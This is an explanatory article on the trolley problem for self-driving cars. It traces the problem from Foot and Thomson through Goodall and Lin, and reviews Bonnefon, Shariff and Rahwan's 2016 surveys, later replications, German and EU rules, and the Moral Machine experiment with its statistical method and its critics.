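# The trolley problem for self-driving cars: Bonnefon's surveys, the Moral Machine and their critics

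## How the trolley problem came to self-driving cars

A self-driving car is one whose software does all the driving, so nobody inside has to be ready to take over. Papers often call it an "autonomous vehicle" or "automated vehicle", both shortened to AV. Such cars will sometimes crash, and in a few of those crashes the way the car brakes or steers may determine who dies. Since about 2012, engineers, lawyers and philosophers have argued over what the software should do in those crashes, borrowing many of their examples from the trolley problem, a puzzle in moral philosophy that dates from 1967.

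In 2015, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan began asking the public whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Their 2016 surveys found that people approved of cars they would not want to buy, and their 2018 Moral Machine experiment gathered about 40 million choices. In both projects, they assumed that a crashing car is like a runaway trolley in some useful way.

### The driver and the surgeon

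The trolley problem began with a runaway tram in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), a paper by the British philosopher Philippa Foot. Foot wanted to know when a person may harm some people to help others. In her example, the tram's driver can only choose between two narrow tracks, with five workmen on one and one on the other, and anyone on the track he takes will die. Foot assumed people would say without hesitation that he should steer towards the one. She compared him with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and sending him to his death. Most people find this appalling, even though it would also sacrifice one life to save five.

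Later in the same paper Foot asks why nobody may kill a person to get "spare parts" for grafting on to others. This medical case soon replaced the judge as the usual contrast, as Lillehammer recounts in *The Trolley Problem*, an essay collection from 2023. The version most people now tell comes from the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who also gave the problem its name. In an article also called *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) describes a surgeon with five patients who will die today without transplants. Two need a lung, two a kidney and one a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks him to give up his organs, and he declines. Everybody Thomson asked said that the surgeon may not operate anyway, and everybody she asked about the driver said that he may turn the trolley.

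Neither case is much of a puzzle on its own. The difficulty comes from comparing them, because in both, one person dies and five live if the agent acts. If only the number of deaths mattered, the two answers should be the same.

Foot explained the mismatch by distinguishing a negative duty not to injure others from a less strict positive duty to aid them. The tram driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should do the least injury he can. A surgeon who does nothing fails to aid five people but injures nobody, and he could aid the five only by breaking the stricter duty towards a sixth. In Thomson's shorter wording, the driver chooses between killing one and killing five, while the surgeon chooses between killing one and letting five die.

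Thomson found this attractive but did not think it could be the whole answer. Suppose the driver has fainted and a passer-by happens to be standing next to a switch. If the passer-by leaves the switch alone, the five die but the passer-by has not killed them. Throwing it means killing one. On Foot's account the passer-by should therefore leave it, and yet Thomson thought it permissible to throw it. (She later changed her mind, as Lillehammer's introduction notes, and philosophers still disagree about which of her two views was right.)

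In philosophy, the trolley problem is to explain why killing one person to save five seems permissible in some cases and wrong in others. Writers on self-driving cars often use the name for any crash in which somebody must get hurt. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, objects to this usage because the problem was never to work out what to do in a single case. A single imagined choice is better called a trolley case. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, gives the conditions for a trolley case involving a car. The car must take one of two actions, and its software has determined what each will lead to. Each action distributes benefits and burdens among at least two parties, whose interests cannot all be met.

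Bonnefon's team could survey thousands of people about a trolley case and count their answers, but this would not solve the trolley problem, which is to explain what, if anything, justifies those answers.

### From trains to cars

The trolley problem reached machines through machine ethics, the attempt to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) began their case for the new field with Foot's driver and asked what a computer would do in his place. They suggested that trolley cases might be "one of the first frontiers for machine ethics", at a time when driverless trains were common at airports and had begun to appear on the Paris and Copenhagen metros. Wallach and Allen repeated the remark, still about trains, in their 2009 book *Moral Machines*. Nyholm quotes it in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and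 the Trolley Problem* (2023) as an early instance of the comparison.

Allen and colleagues wanted machines that act as if they were moral agents, and left open whether a machine could ever really be one. Hundreds of engineers may work on the parts of one complex system, and often none of them can predict how the whole will behave in a new situation. The designers' good intentions might therefore not be enough, and the system itself would need some way to weigh the harm it could do.

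A car's software has more paths to choose from than a train's because a car isn't confined to rails. In early 2012 Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, began raising a variation of the trolley case with engineers. He recalled in Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (2015) that he meant to show that a design question does not always have one right answer and that engineers should not presume to know it. That November the writer Gary Marcus published an example in *The New Yorker* about a bus in a self-driving car's path.

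Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, turned the example into an engineering problem. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, first had to meet the reply that a good enough car would never crash. Goodall pictured a faultless car waiting at a red light, with other vehicles on every side and a distracted truck driver coming up behind. No software can get it out of there. Goodall then adapted Marcus's bus. A self-driving car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane, which leaves three options:

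- The car can veer left and go off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving only itself.
- It can meet the bus head-on, in a moderate crash involving both vehicles.
- It can try to squeeze past on the right. If the bus corrects its course, nobody is hurt. The bus probably will not, and then the two collide off-centre, which is more dangerous than meeting head-on.

A human driver would react by reflex. The car's reaction follows from logic that a programmer wrote months or years before, with time to think, and for Goodall this is what makes it a moral decision. The software can only estimate what each path will lead to. (Foot had noticed the same gap between her story and life: the man on the track might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel.) Goodall therefore offered a simple formula for scoring a path X:

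f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

For each path the car could take, the software multiplies the severity of every possible outcome x, s(x), by its probability and adds up the results. The car should take the path with the lowest total. The main technical difficulty is estimating the probabilities, while the main moral difficulty is setting the severities, because somebody has to put deaths, injuries and property damage on a single scale.

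In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, the philosopher Patrick Lin (2016) applies such arithmetic to a self-driving car on a narrow cliff road. A school bus with 28 children comes round the corner, partly in the car's lane. With the bus driver and the car's one occupant, that makes 30 people. If each has a one-in-three chance of dying in a collision, the expected number of deaths is ten. Going over the cliff would kill only the car's occupant, but with certainty, so the expected number is one. If severity means the number of deaths, the car should go over the cliff. If the oncoming vehicle were instead a car carrying five people, and each of the six people involved had a one-in-ten chance of dying, a collision would cause 0.6 expected deaths, so by the same measure the self-driving car should stay on the road.

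This is utilitarian reasoning. Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total benefit, counting everyone's benefit equally. In a crash where only lives are at stake, that means minimizing the number of deaths.

Neither Goodall nor Lin was satisfied with utilitarianism. Its main problem, according to Goodall (2014) in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, is that it does not recognise individual rights. A car that must hit one of two motorcyclists would hit the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive, and this penalises the rider for being careful. Lin uses the same example and adds that some riders might stop wearing helmets in response. Lin was also uneasy about the car going over the cliff. A driver might nobly choose to do so, but that is different from a machine making the choice for an occupant who never knew it was possible.

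Lin also devised a trolley case that raises the old question of killing versus letting die. A person driving by hand is about to run over five pedestrians when the car's crash-avoidance system takes control and swerves, killing one pedestrian standing to the side. If the system had not stepped in, the car's maker could have said that it merely let five people die, but now its product has killed someone. The case is Thomson's passer-by at the switch with the added issue of the manufacturer's liability. A car that is already driving itself looks more like Foot's tram driver, since it may run somebody down whichever way it goes, and there Foot's rule and the utilitarian one will often agree.

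The critics who dispute the whole comparison include two people who had drawn it early. Smith, writing for Robohub in January 2015, called such dilemmas overhyped. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, feared that the public would come to see them as the only ethical question about self-driving cars.

### Why ask the public

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan set out their programme in October 2015 in *Autonomous Vehicles Need Experimental Ethics*. They wrote that they had not found a single scientific article on the choices a car must make when harm is unavoidable, which overlooks Goodall's work of the year before. Bonnefon is a psychologist at the Toulouse School of Economics. In 2015 Shariff was a psychologist at the University of Oregon and Rahwan a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab. Nyholm describes the wider Moral Machine team as psychologists and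 behavioural economists, and remarks that moral philosophers did not run the study.

Experimental ethics is the study of moral judgement by survey and experiment. Researchers describe an imagined case to many people, change a detail for some of them, and see whether the answers change. By 2015 they had done this many times with trolley cases, and had come to call any choice to sacrifice one person for several "utilitarian". This label is loose, and in Lillehammer's collection Guy Kahane and Jim Everett argue that some of the answers psychologists describe this way have little to do with utilitarianism.

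Bonnefon and colleagues wanted to use these methods because they saw that the goals for the rules could conflict. The rules should be reasonably consistent, and they should not outrage the public or put off buyers. If most people think that a car should swerve and kill one passer-by to save several pedestrians, a rule of minimising deaths fits their opinion. But the same rule, applied consistently, has the car drive into a wall and kill its own passenger when that would save several pedestrians, and people may refuse to buy a car that might kill them. The team granted that such situations could be exceedingly rare, but expected them to get wide publicity and to influence people's decisions far more than their frequency warranted.

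Lost sales matter morally as well as commercially. The team cited an estimate that self-driving cars could eliminate up to 90% of traffic accidents. If that is roughly right, rules that citizens reject could lead to more deaths by keeping people in more dangerous cars. The 2018 paper on the Moral Machine, which Nyholm quotes, calls the work of ethicists "useless" if citizens disagree with their solution and reject the cars.

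The argument depends on the cars being safer than human drivers, which nobody had shown when the team began. Goodall repeats Smith's calculation that a self-driving car would have to cover 300 million miles without a fatal crash to establish with 99% confidence that it has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers do. The argument also does not make the majority right. Bonnefon and colleagues said that polls cannot settle the ethics, and that survey data should inform the rules without dictating them.

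The older trolley experiments could not supply those data because they were about what a human bystander should do at the switch. A self-driving car is a product, so researchers can ask whether people would buy it, how they expect manufacturers to program it, and whether they would accept a law that makes it sacrifice its passenger.

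## The 2016 surveys: approving of cars that people would not buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, reported six online surveys they ran between June and November 2015. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for money, and paid them 25 cents each. The six samples totaled 1,928 people. Every survey ended with an easy question about the scene the participant had just read, such as how many pedestrians were on the road. The team excluded anyone who answered it wrong, typically about one in ten participants.

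Most of the questions concern two imaginary cars. One is utilitarian and minimises deaths, even if its own passenger dies. The other is self-protective and protects its passengers, however many other people are harmed.

### The six studies

In Study 1, 182 people considered a car that could either kill ten pedestrians or sacrifice its one passenger, and 76% of them thought sacrificing the passenger was the more moral choice. They then rated the most moral way to program such cars, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise the number of casualties), and the median answer was 85. When they predicted how manufacturers would program the cars, the median was 70. So, if anything, they expected the cars to be less utilitarian than they ought to be, and weren't worried about coldly calculating machines.

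Study 2 (451 people) varied the number of pedestrians from one to 100. Only 23% approved of killing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, which saves no lives overall. Approval rose with the number saved and was already strong at five.

In Study 3 the team asked 259 people to picture themselves in the car, in some cases with a co-worker or a family member beside them. Adding a family member made the sacrifice seem less moral, but the average rating stayed above the middle of the scale (95% confidence interval 54 to 66). The participants also rated how likely they were to buy each car, on a scale from 1 to 100. The median was only 50 even for the self-protective car, and 19 for the utilitarian car that would kill them and their relative.

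Study 4 (267 people) separated approval from willingness to buy more carefully. Each participant divided 100 points among several crash algorithms three times, according to how moral the algorithms were, how comfortable the participant was with other people's cars having them, and how likely the participant was to buy a car with them. An algorithm that kills its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but 33 for purchase. An algorithm that swerves into one pedestrian to save ten scored well on all three, so participants were apparently quite willing to buy a car that sacrifices one person for ten if they were not that person.

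The last two studies were about the law. In Study 5, 376 people judged a sacrifice made by either a human driver or an algorithm to save one pedestrian or ten. They rated it about equally moral whether the human or the algorithm made it, with a median of 70 out of 100. They were more willing to see the law enforce the sacrifice for algorithms than for human drivers, but average support stayed below 50 in every version. Support was highest for an algorithm saving ten people, with a confidence interval of 33 to 46.

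The 393 participants in Study 6 said whether the government should require cars to minimise casualties, and whether they would buy a car under such a rule. Support for the rule was again below the midpoint, even among people who imagined riding alone and dying to save ten. The median likelihood of buying was 59 without the rule and 21 with it.

### The social dilemma

Bonnefon and colleagues thought they had found a social dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. Their participants wanted other people to drive utilitarian cars, but each had a reason to ride in a self-protective one.

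An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose everybody in a town owns a self-driving car and also walks. Each cell below gives your yearly risk of dying in a crash, in chances per million, first as a passenger in your own car and then as a pedestrian in front of somebody else's.

| | Everyone else has a utilitarian car | Everyone else has a self-protective car |
|---|---|---|
| You buy a utilitarian car | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 5 = 7 |
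| You buy a self-protective car | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 5 = 6 |

Buying the self-protective car makes you safer by one chance in a million, whatever the others do. The same is true for each of your neighbours, but if you all buy it, you each face a risk of 6 in a million when it could have been 4.

The example depends on everyone walking about equally often. Someone who goes everywhere by car gets little benefit from other people's utilitarian cars, so a utilitarian rule is mostly a disadvantage to them. People who mainly ride and people who mainly walk would have an ordinary conflict of interest, which is harder to fix than a social dilemma because the rule does not benefit everyone.

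### Could a life-saving rule cost lives?

Governments often respond to social dilemmas with compulsion, such as requiring children to be vaccinated before they start school. Bonnefon's team thought a similar rule for cars might be both necessary and self-defeating, because it might deter people from buying safer cars and so lead to more deaths than it prevented.

Whether that is right depends on how many lives the rule would save and how long it would delay adoption. Suppose human drivers kill 40,000 people a year, roughly the American toll, and self-driving cars would prevent 90% of those deaths, the optimistic estimate the team cited. Full adoption would then save 36,000 lives a year and leave 4,000 deaths. Suppose also that utilitarian programming would prevent 1% of the remaining deaths, or 40 a year, a percentage invented for this example. If the rule delayed the whole changeover by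 one year, 36,000 more people would die, and the programming would take 900 years to save that many.

Now suppose the cars prevent only 10% of deaths. A year's delay costs 4,000 lives, the rule saves 360 a year, and it breaks even after about 11 years. If the cars are no safer than human drivers, delay costs nothing at all. So the argument is very strong when the cars are much safer and sacrifices are rarely called for, and it weakens quickly as either assumption fails. (When sacrifices are rarely called for, there is also not much reason to have the rule.)

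The argument also assumes that the rule would cause a delay, and the surveys are weak evidence for that. A fall from 59 to 21 on a rating scale is a change in what people say they would choose in a hypothetical case. It doesn't show how many customers would be lost, and nobody can convert it into years of delay. The team acknowledged that Mechanical Turk workers are not necessarily representative of Americans, and the younger men among them were keener on self-driving cars than the rest. The team also warned that the gap reflected public feeling "at the very beginning of a new public issue" and might not last.

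The certainty of the scenarios seems to me the most serious difficulty—

the participants had just read about a crash in which the car would certainly kill them. A real buyer would face a tiny chance of such a crash, along with a much lower chance of crashing at all. Go back to the invented town and suppose that driving by hand carries a risk of 10 per million, against 1 in a self-protective car and 2 in a utilitarian one. If the law allows only utilitarian cars, somebody who refuses to buy one and keeps driving by hand has chosen the most dangerous option available. People may well do this, since they often fear vivid risks more than likely ones. But it would be a mistake about their own interests, and better information might correct it, which is not true of the temptation in a social dilemma.

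### Passenger or pedestrian

All the purchase questions put the participant inside the car. In a commentary on the surveys, *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017) objected that people who buy cars are also pedestrians, and that the participants may not have thought of this.

Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, who had co-written the commentary with others, later tested the idea in *Autonomous Vehicles*. They gave 300 people an imaginary £50,000, all of which had to be spent, to divide between a utilitarian car, which swerves and kills its passenger, and a car that stays on course and kills ten pedestrians. Participants who read that they were the passenger spent about £10,000 less on the utilitarian car than on the other. Those who read that they could be either the passenger or one of the pedestrians spent about £30,000 more on it. In a repeat with 300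 new people, the first group spent £6,000 less on the utilitarian car and the second group spent £28,000 more.

The small change of wording produced a huge reversal, but it does not quite dissolve the social dilemma. Buyers are hardly ever pedestrians in front of their own cars. When they walk, the programming of other people's cars protects them, and their own purchase does not change that. The experimenters told participants that they might be on either side of the same crash, which removed the chance to free-ride, so the answers look more like votes on a rule for everybody. Martin and colleagues intended an even chance of being passenger or pedestrian, but the wording gave no odds. A participant who imagined being any one of eleven people, ten of them on the road, could favour swerving out of self-interest alone.

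Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, used that kind of self-interest on purpose. Their participants first considered a crash without knowing which of the people in it they would be. A law requiring the car to swerve would therefore give them a one-in-ten chance of dying. People who had done this exercise then gave more utilitarian answers to a policy question about self-driving cars. If opposition to a utilitarian rule weakens this easily, the low support in Studies 5 and 6 may partly reflect who the participants imagined themselves to be in the crash.

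In Germany, Mayer, Bell and Buchner compared the preferences of passengers and pedestrians directly in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (2021). They randomly assigned people to the role of passenger, pedestrian or observer, and showed them sketches of a car that had to hit either an obstacle, killing the passenger, or the pedestrians ahead. Each person had 15 seconds to choose. Across two experiments with a total of 690 people, those in the passenger role were the least willing to sacrifice the passenger and those in the pedestrian role the most willing, whatever the number of lives at stake. Yet most people in the passenger role still chose to sacrifice themselves when this would save two or more people.

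Two further experiments put up to ten people in the car and one pedestrian on the road. The preference reversed, and even participants in the pedestrian's role tended to sacrifice the pedestrian to save several passengers. Participants in both roles favoured protecting themselves, but the number of people at risk also influenced their choices.

People might say they would sacrifice themselves just to look good. Mayer and colleagues checked this in a fifth experiment with a technique that hides individual answers. Each participant considers two statements, one on the sensitive subject and one on something harmless, such as having a birthday in November or December, and reveals only whether exactly one of them is true. Because the researchers know how common those birthdays are, they can work out how many people the sensitive statement is true for without knowing which ones. They found that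 the willingness to sacrifice oneself did not come from wanting to look good. This makes the moral half of Bonnefon's result more credible, but it doesn't show whether people would buy a car that might sacrifice them.

Later surveys have only partly reproduced the finding about what people would buy. Liu and Liu found in 2021 that 580 Chinese participants would pay more for a car that saves its occupants, a preference similar to that of the Americans surveyed earlier. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, found a different pattern among 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan. Participants could choose a car that saves the most people, one that saves its occupants, one that saves pedestrians, or one that chooses at random. In Britain, 55% thought that all cars should save the most people and 46% wanted to buy such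 a car, while only 23% wanted one that saves its occupants. In Japan, 55% favoured saving pedestrians as the general rule and 57% would buy a car that did so.

The gap between what participants considered moral and what they would buy remained, but it was far smaller than in the American surveys. It grew again when participants thought about their family. Among the British participants, 57% chose the car that saves its occupants when they imagined a young relative who would often ride in the car, and 50% chose the car that saves pedestrians when they imagined a young relative who would often be a pedestrian.

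Takaguchi and colleagues also found that any compulsory setting made people less willing to buy. Before a setting was specified, 74% of the British participants said they were likely to buy a self-driving car. If every car had to save its occupants, the figure fell to 47%. This complicates Study 6, because it suggests that buyers may dislike any imposed setting, not only the utilitarian one. The researchers concluded that letting owners choose would put the most self-driving cars on the road. However, their initial question specified no setting, so part of the drop could come from having to think about the crash.

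### What the law came to require

Bonnefon's team imagined a government that orders cars to minimise deaths. The first official rules, issued by Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving in 2017, did not require this. Rule 7 puts human life above everything else, so a car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. Rule 9 covers crashes in which somebody must get hurt. It bans distinguishing between people by personal features such as age or sex, and setting victims off against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Under the same rule, people who take part in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who do not.

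In *Autonome Fahrzeuge und moralische Dilemmas*, Mayer (2022) explains the last sentence on the grounds that people who use self-driving cars bring the risk onto the road and are responsible for it. A car therefore may not kill a bystander to save its passengers. This rules out the self-protective car of the surveys but does not require the utilitarian one. Mayer's own participants judged differently and would sacrifice one pedestrian to save enough passengers.

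In May 2021 the Bundestag, the German parliament, turned part of this into law with an act on autonomous driving. A driverless car must have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm, with human life as the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The act does not specify whether the number of people at risk matters, or whether passengers take priority over pedestrians. An EU regulation of 2022 on the approval of fully automated vehicles also bans weighing people by personal characteristics, and it adds that protecting people outside the vehicle must not rank below protecting those inside.

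European lawmakers restricted what manufacturers may offer, but they never required cars to kill their passengers to save a greater number of people. Because nobody has imposed such a rule, the backlash that Study 6 suggested it would provoke remains untested.

### When people hire the car

The surveys also assumed that people would buy self-driving cars. Many people now encounter them as robotaxis, which a company owns and sells rides in. The company decides how the software behaves, and the rider doesn't choose between a utilitarian and a self-protective setting.

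This removes the purchase decision but not every reason for the dilemma. In a further experiment, Martin and colleagues asked 300 people about riding as well as buying, and the answers were nearly the same. People who saw themselves only as passengers preferred to ride in the self-protective car, so a company advertising such a car might win customers from its rivals. But the company also needs continued permission from cities and regulators, and it may have to pay when its cars injure people on the street. Individual buyers face much less of that pressure. A regulator can also deal with a few fleet operators more easily than with millions of owners.

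The change weakens the delay argument less, because that argument depends on how safe the cars are and how readily people use them. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, has published comparisons in which its driverless cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. People's choice to ride in these cars is real behaviour, which the surveys could not observe. But it is weak evidence of whether they would accept a utilitarian car, because riders do not know whom the car would spare.

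Acceptance may depend more on how the public reacts after a crash than on any setting announced beforehand. In *Humans, machines, and double standards* (Mayer, Buchner and Bell, 2023), participants judged the same action in the same crash less justifiable when a self-driving car took it than when a human driver did. Participants in the earlier Study 5 had made no such distinction. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) found that Chinese participants generally preferred utilitarian decisions but wanted a human driver to make them. In the first of its two experiments, 141 of the 254 participants said they already had experience with fully self-driving vehicles.

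## The Moral Machine: 40 million choices about whom to spare

The 2016 surveys varied only one or two details of a crash at a time, such as the number of pedestrians or who was sitting beside the participant. A dozen such details combine into millions of different crashes, too many for a few hundred paid participants to judge. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan therefore worked with others to build the Moral Machine, a website that turned these dilemmas into a game people would want to share. It opened in June 2016 and was eventually available in ten languages. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million choices by about 2.3 million visitors in 233 countries and territories.

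### What a visitor saw

The Moral Machine shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have suddenly failed. Two drawings show its only options, staying in its lane or swerving, and a skull marks each character who will die. The visitor answers the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the drawings. In one example, staying in the lane kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car.

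The site drew on a cast of 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, doctors, athletes, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat, and put between one and five of them on each side. A session had 13 dilemmas. One was completely random, and the other twelve tested six factors, two dilemmas for each:

- humans or pets
- more characters or fewer
- younger characters or older ones
- women or men
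- fit characters or large ones
- characters of higher or lower social status

In every dilemma the software also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. With these three, there were nine factors and about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anybody saw the same one twice.

An age dilemma had the same number of people and the same mix of sexes on both sides, for example two boys and a girl against two elderly men and an elderly woman. "Young" meant younger than the other side, so an ordinary adult counted as young against an elderly person and as old against a child.

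### How choices became scores

Awad and colleagues did not get their main results by asking visitors how much age mattered to them. Awad and colleagues inferred this with conjoint analysis, a method that varies many features of two options at once and works out from people's choices how much each feature counts. Their measure was the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. This is the change in the probability of being spared when one feature changes, averaged over all the other features. For age it is

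AMCE = Σ [P(spared | younger, r) − P(spared | older, r)] · P(r)

Here r stands for one combination of the other features, such as pedestrians crossing legally in the car's own lane. For each combination, the formula subtracts the probability that visitors spare an older group from the probability that they spare a younger group in the same position. It then multiplies each difference by the weight given to that combination and adds up the results.

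Suppose, with invented numbers, that the only other feature is whether the car has to swerve. Visitors spare the younger group 80% of the time when that means staying in the lane and 70% of the time when it means swerving. They therefore spare the older group 30% of the time when that means staying in the lane and 20% of the time when it means swerving. The gap between young and old is 50 points in both cases, so the AMCE is 0.50.

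The real AMCE for age was 0.49. This is easily misread as 49% of people favouring the young, which would be a minority, but it is the difference between two probabilities. Age dilemmas always set a younger group against an older one, and visitors had to spare exactly one of them. If they spared the younger group with probability p, they spared the older group with probability 1 − p. So

p − (1 − p) = 0.49, which gives p = 0.745.

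Visitors spared the young in roughly three out of four of these choices. By the same calculation, the AMCE of 0.06 for staying in the lane means they chose staying over swerving about 53% of the time.

The conversion works only because of how the team built the dilemmas. If the site had also included dilemmas with young people on both sides or old people on both sides, and given those cases equal weight, the AMCE for age would have halved even if everyone's preferences had stayed the same.

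A three-in-four share of choices also doesn't mean that three in four people preferred to spare the young. Everyone may have spared the young three times in four, or half the visitors may have always spared them while the other half ignored age. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik showed in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (2022) that an AMCE can even point in the opposite direction from what most people prefer. If 60 out of 100 visitors spare the young in 45% of their choices and the other 40 always spare them, the young survive in 67% of all choices. The AMCE is then 0.34 in favour of the young, although most visitors lean slightly towards the old.

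### Whom the visitors spared

The three strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The next strongest were for people crossing legally over people crossing illegally, and for people of high status over those of low status, though the team tested status only by comparing executives with homeless people. Visitors had weaker preferences for the fit over the large, women over men, pedestrians over passengers, and staying in the lane over swerving.

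Awad and colleagues thought the last two were too weak to matter much for policy. The near-tie between pedestrians and passengers is still interesting, because in the later survey experiments people's answers depended on whether they pictured themselves in the car or on the road. Visitors to the Moral Machine judged the crashes as outsiders and treated the two groups almost alike.

In *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles in the moral machine*, Bertheau, Boetzel and Herrmann (2025) repeated part of the game in a laboratory with 34 people. These participants also favoured humans, larger groups and pedestrians. Their slight preference for staying in the lane could have been due to chance.

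The random dilemmas let the team compare individual characters with an ordinary adult. The baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman were the most likely to be spared, while the criminal was less likely to be spared than the dog. A girl's probability of being spared was 0.15 higher than an adult's, and a cat's was 0.16 lower.

The preference for the young conflicts with the German rule against weighing personal features. Awad and colleagues warned of a strong backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices children, but they did not say that lawmakers should follow public opinion on this.

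Of the visitors who played, 492,921 also answered questions about their age, gender, income, education, politics and religion. None of these traits had a large effect on any of the nine preferences, and none reversed a preference. For example, both men and women tended to spare women, although the tendency was stronger among women.

### Three groups of countries

The team next compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents. They calculated nine AMCEs for each country and rescaled them to show how far the country was above or below the average. A clustering program then started with every country as its own group and repeatedly merged the groups that were most alike. At the top level this left three large clusters:

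- **Western:** North America and much of Europe. Visitors here had a stronger preference for staying in the lane.
- **Eastern:** countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The preferences for the young and for people of high status were weaker than elsewhere.
- **Southern:** Latin America, along with France and some places with French influence. The preferences for the young, people of high status, women and the fit were stronger, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker.

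All three clusters had about the same preference for pedestrians over passengers and for people crossing legally.

These are differences of degree. Most countries' AMCEs for age were between about 0.4 and 0.6, and even at 0.4 visitors spared the younger group in 70% of their choices. The names of the clusters are also approximate, since Spain is in the Western cluster and France in the Southern one. When Awad and colleagues divided the countries into nine groups and compared them with the nine regions of an established cultural map, the best one-to-one pairing matched only 54% of the countries, though that is far more than random grouping would match.

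The team also looked for features of countries that correlate with their respondents' preferences. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 when two measures put the countries in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Feature of the country | Stronger preference for sparing | Correlation | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| More individualistic culture | more lives | 0.50 | 87 |
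| More individualistic culture | the young | 0.43 | 87 |
| Stronger rule of law | people crossing legally | 0.30 | 122 |
| Greater income inequality | people of high status | 0.41 | 98 |

Each link has a plausible explanation. Collectivist cultures emphasise respect for older people, and people who grow up with reliable institutions may take rules more seriously. In very unequal countries, people may get used to treating rich and poor differently.

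But nobody can assign countries a culture or a legal system at random, and these features tend to occur together. Countries with a strong rule of law also tend to be rich, for instance, and wealth was also correlated with sparing people who cross legally. The results held up when the team controlled for several such factors, but there may be others they did not measure. Neighbouring countries also share much of their history, so the 98 countries can't be treated as independent pieces of evidence.

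The team itself suggested another explanation for the link with inequality. High-status people may be overrepresented among the website's visitors, especially in unequal countries, and may favour characters like themselves. In that case the correlation would reflect who visited more than what people in each country think.

### Limits of the sample and the scenes

The visitors chose to take part. About 70% were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Forty million choices make the random error tiny (the standard error for age is 0.0008), but they don't correct for an unrepresentative sample.

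Awad and colleagues checked the American answers by reweighting them to match the population's age, gender, income and education. Only the preference for sparing pedestrians changed much. This is reassuring, but reweighting assumes that, for example, the few older women who visited the site think like the many who did not. The team did not repeat the check for the other 129 countries, and told policymakers not to treat the data as definitive evidence of what societies want.

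The scenes also left out all uncertainty. Visitors knew exactly who would die, and the car recognised every child, executive and criminal without error. Awad and colleagues called this technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. Apart from the wider objection that such dilemmas hardly resemble real driving, this certainty could affect the answers. Someone who would spare a child over an adult when sure of the facts may not want a car to swerve into an adult because its software is 60% sure that the figure ahead is a child.

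### When equality is an option

Visitors who thought a car should ignore age or gender could not say so in the game, because they had to click on one of two drawings. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this made people look more supportive of unequal treatment than they are.

Their main study had 2,352 participants from roughly representative samples in the United States and Britain. One group had to choose, for example, between a car that kills men to save women and a car that does the reverse, and 87.7% saved the women. The other group could also choose to treat men and women equally, and 97.9% did.

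The preference for women was one of the weakest in the Moral Machine, where visitors had other differences to consider. In Bigman and Gray's forced choice, gender was the only difference, so a very slight leaning was enough to decide the answer. The 87.7% therefore measures how many people lean towards women, not how strongly.

Two further studies supported the main result. In one, with 843 Americans, the equal option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. For gender, 92.6% of participants still chose this option, as did 88.8% for fitness and 84.7% for status, but 53.1% wanted to spare people who obey the law over people who break it. In the other, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of people and whether it has to swerve, to one that also considers age, gender and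 status.

Bigman and Gray also asked what would happen if the game made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might well show a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars that discriminate by race.

In their reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine team objected that the main study's first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. The study could equally well have described the third option as a car that "indiscriminately" kills children and elderly people, which sounds much less attractive. When the second study used less favourable wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. The team added that visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves when choosing. If everyone had done that, the AMCE for age would have been about zero.

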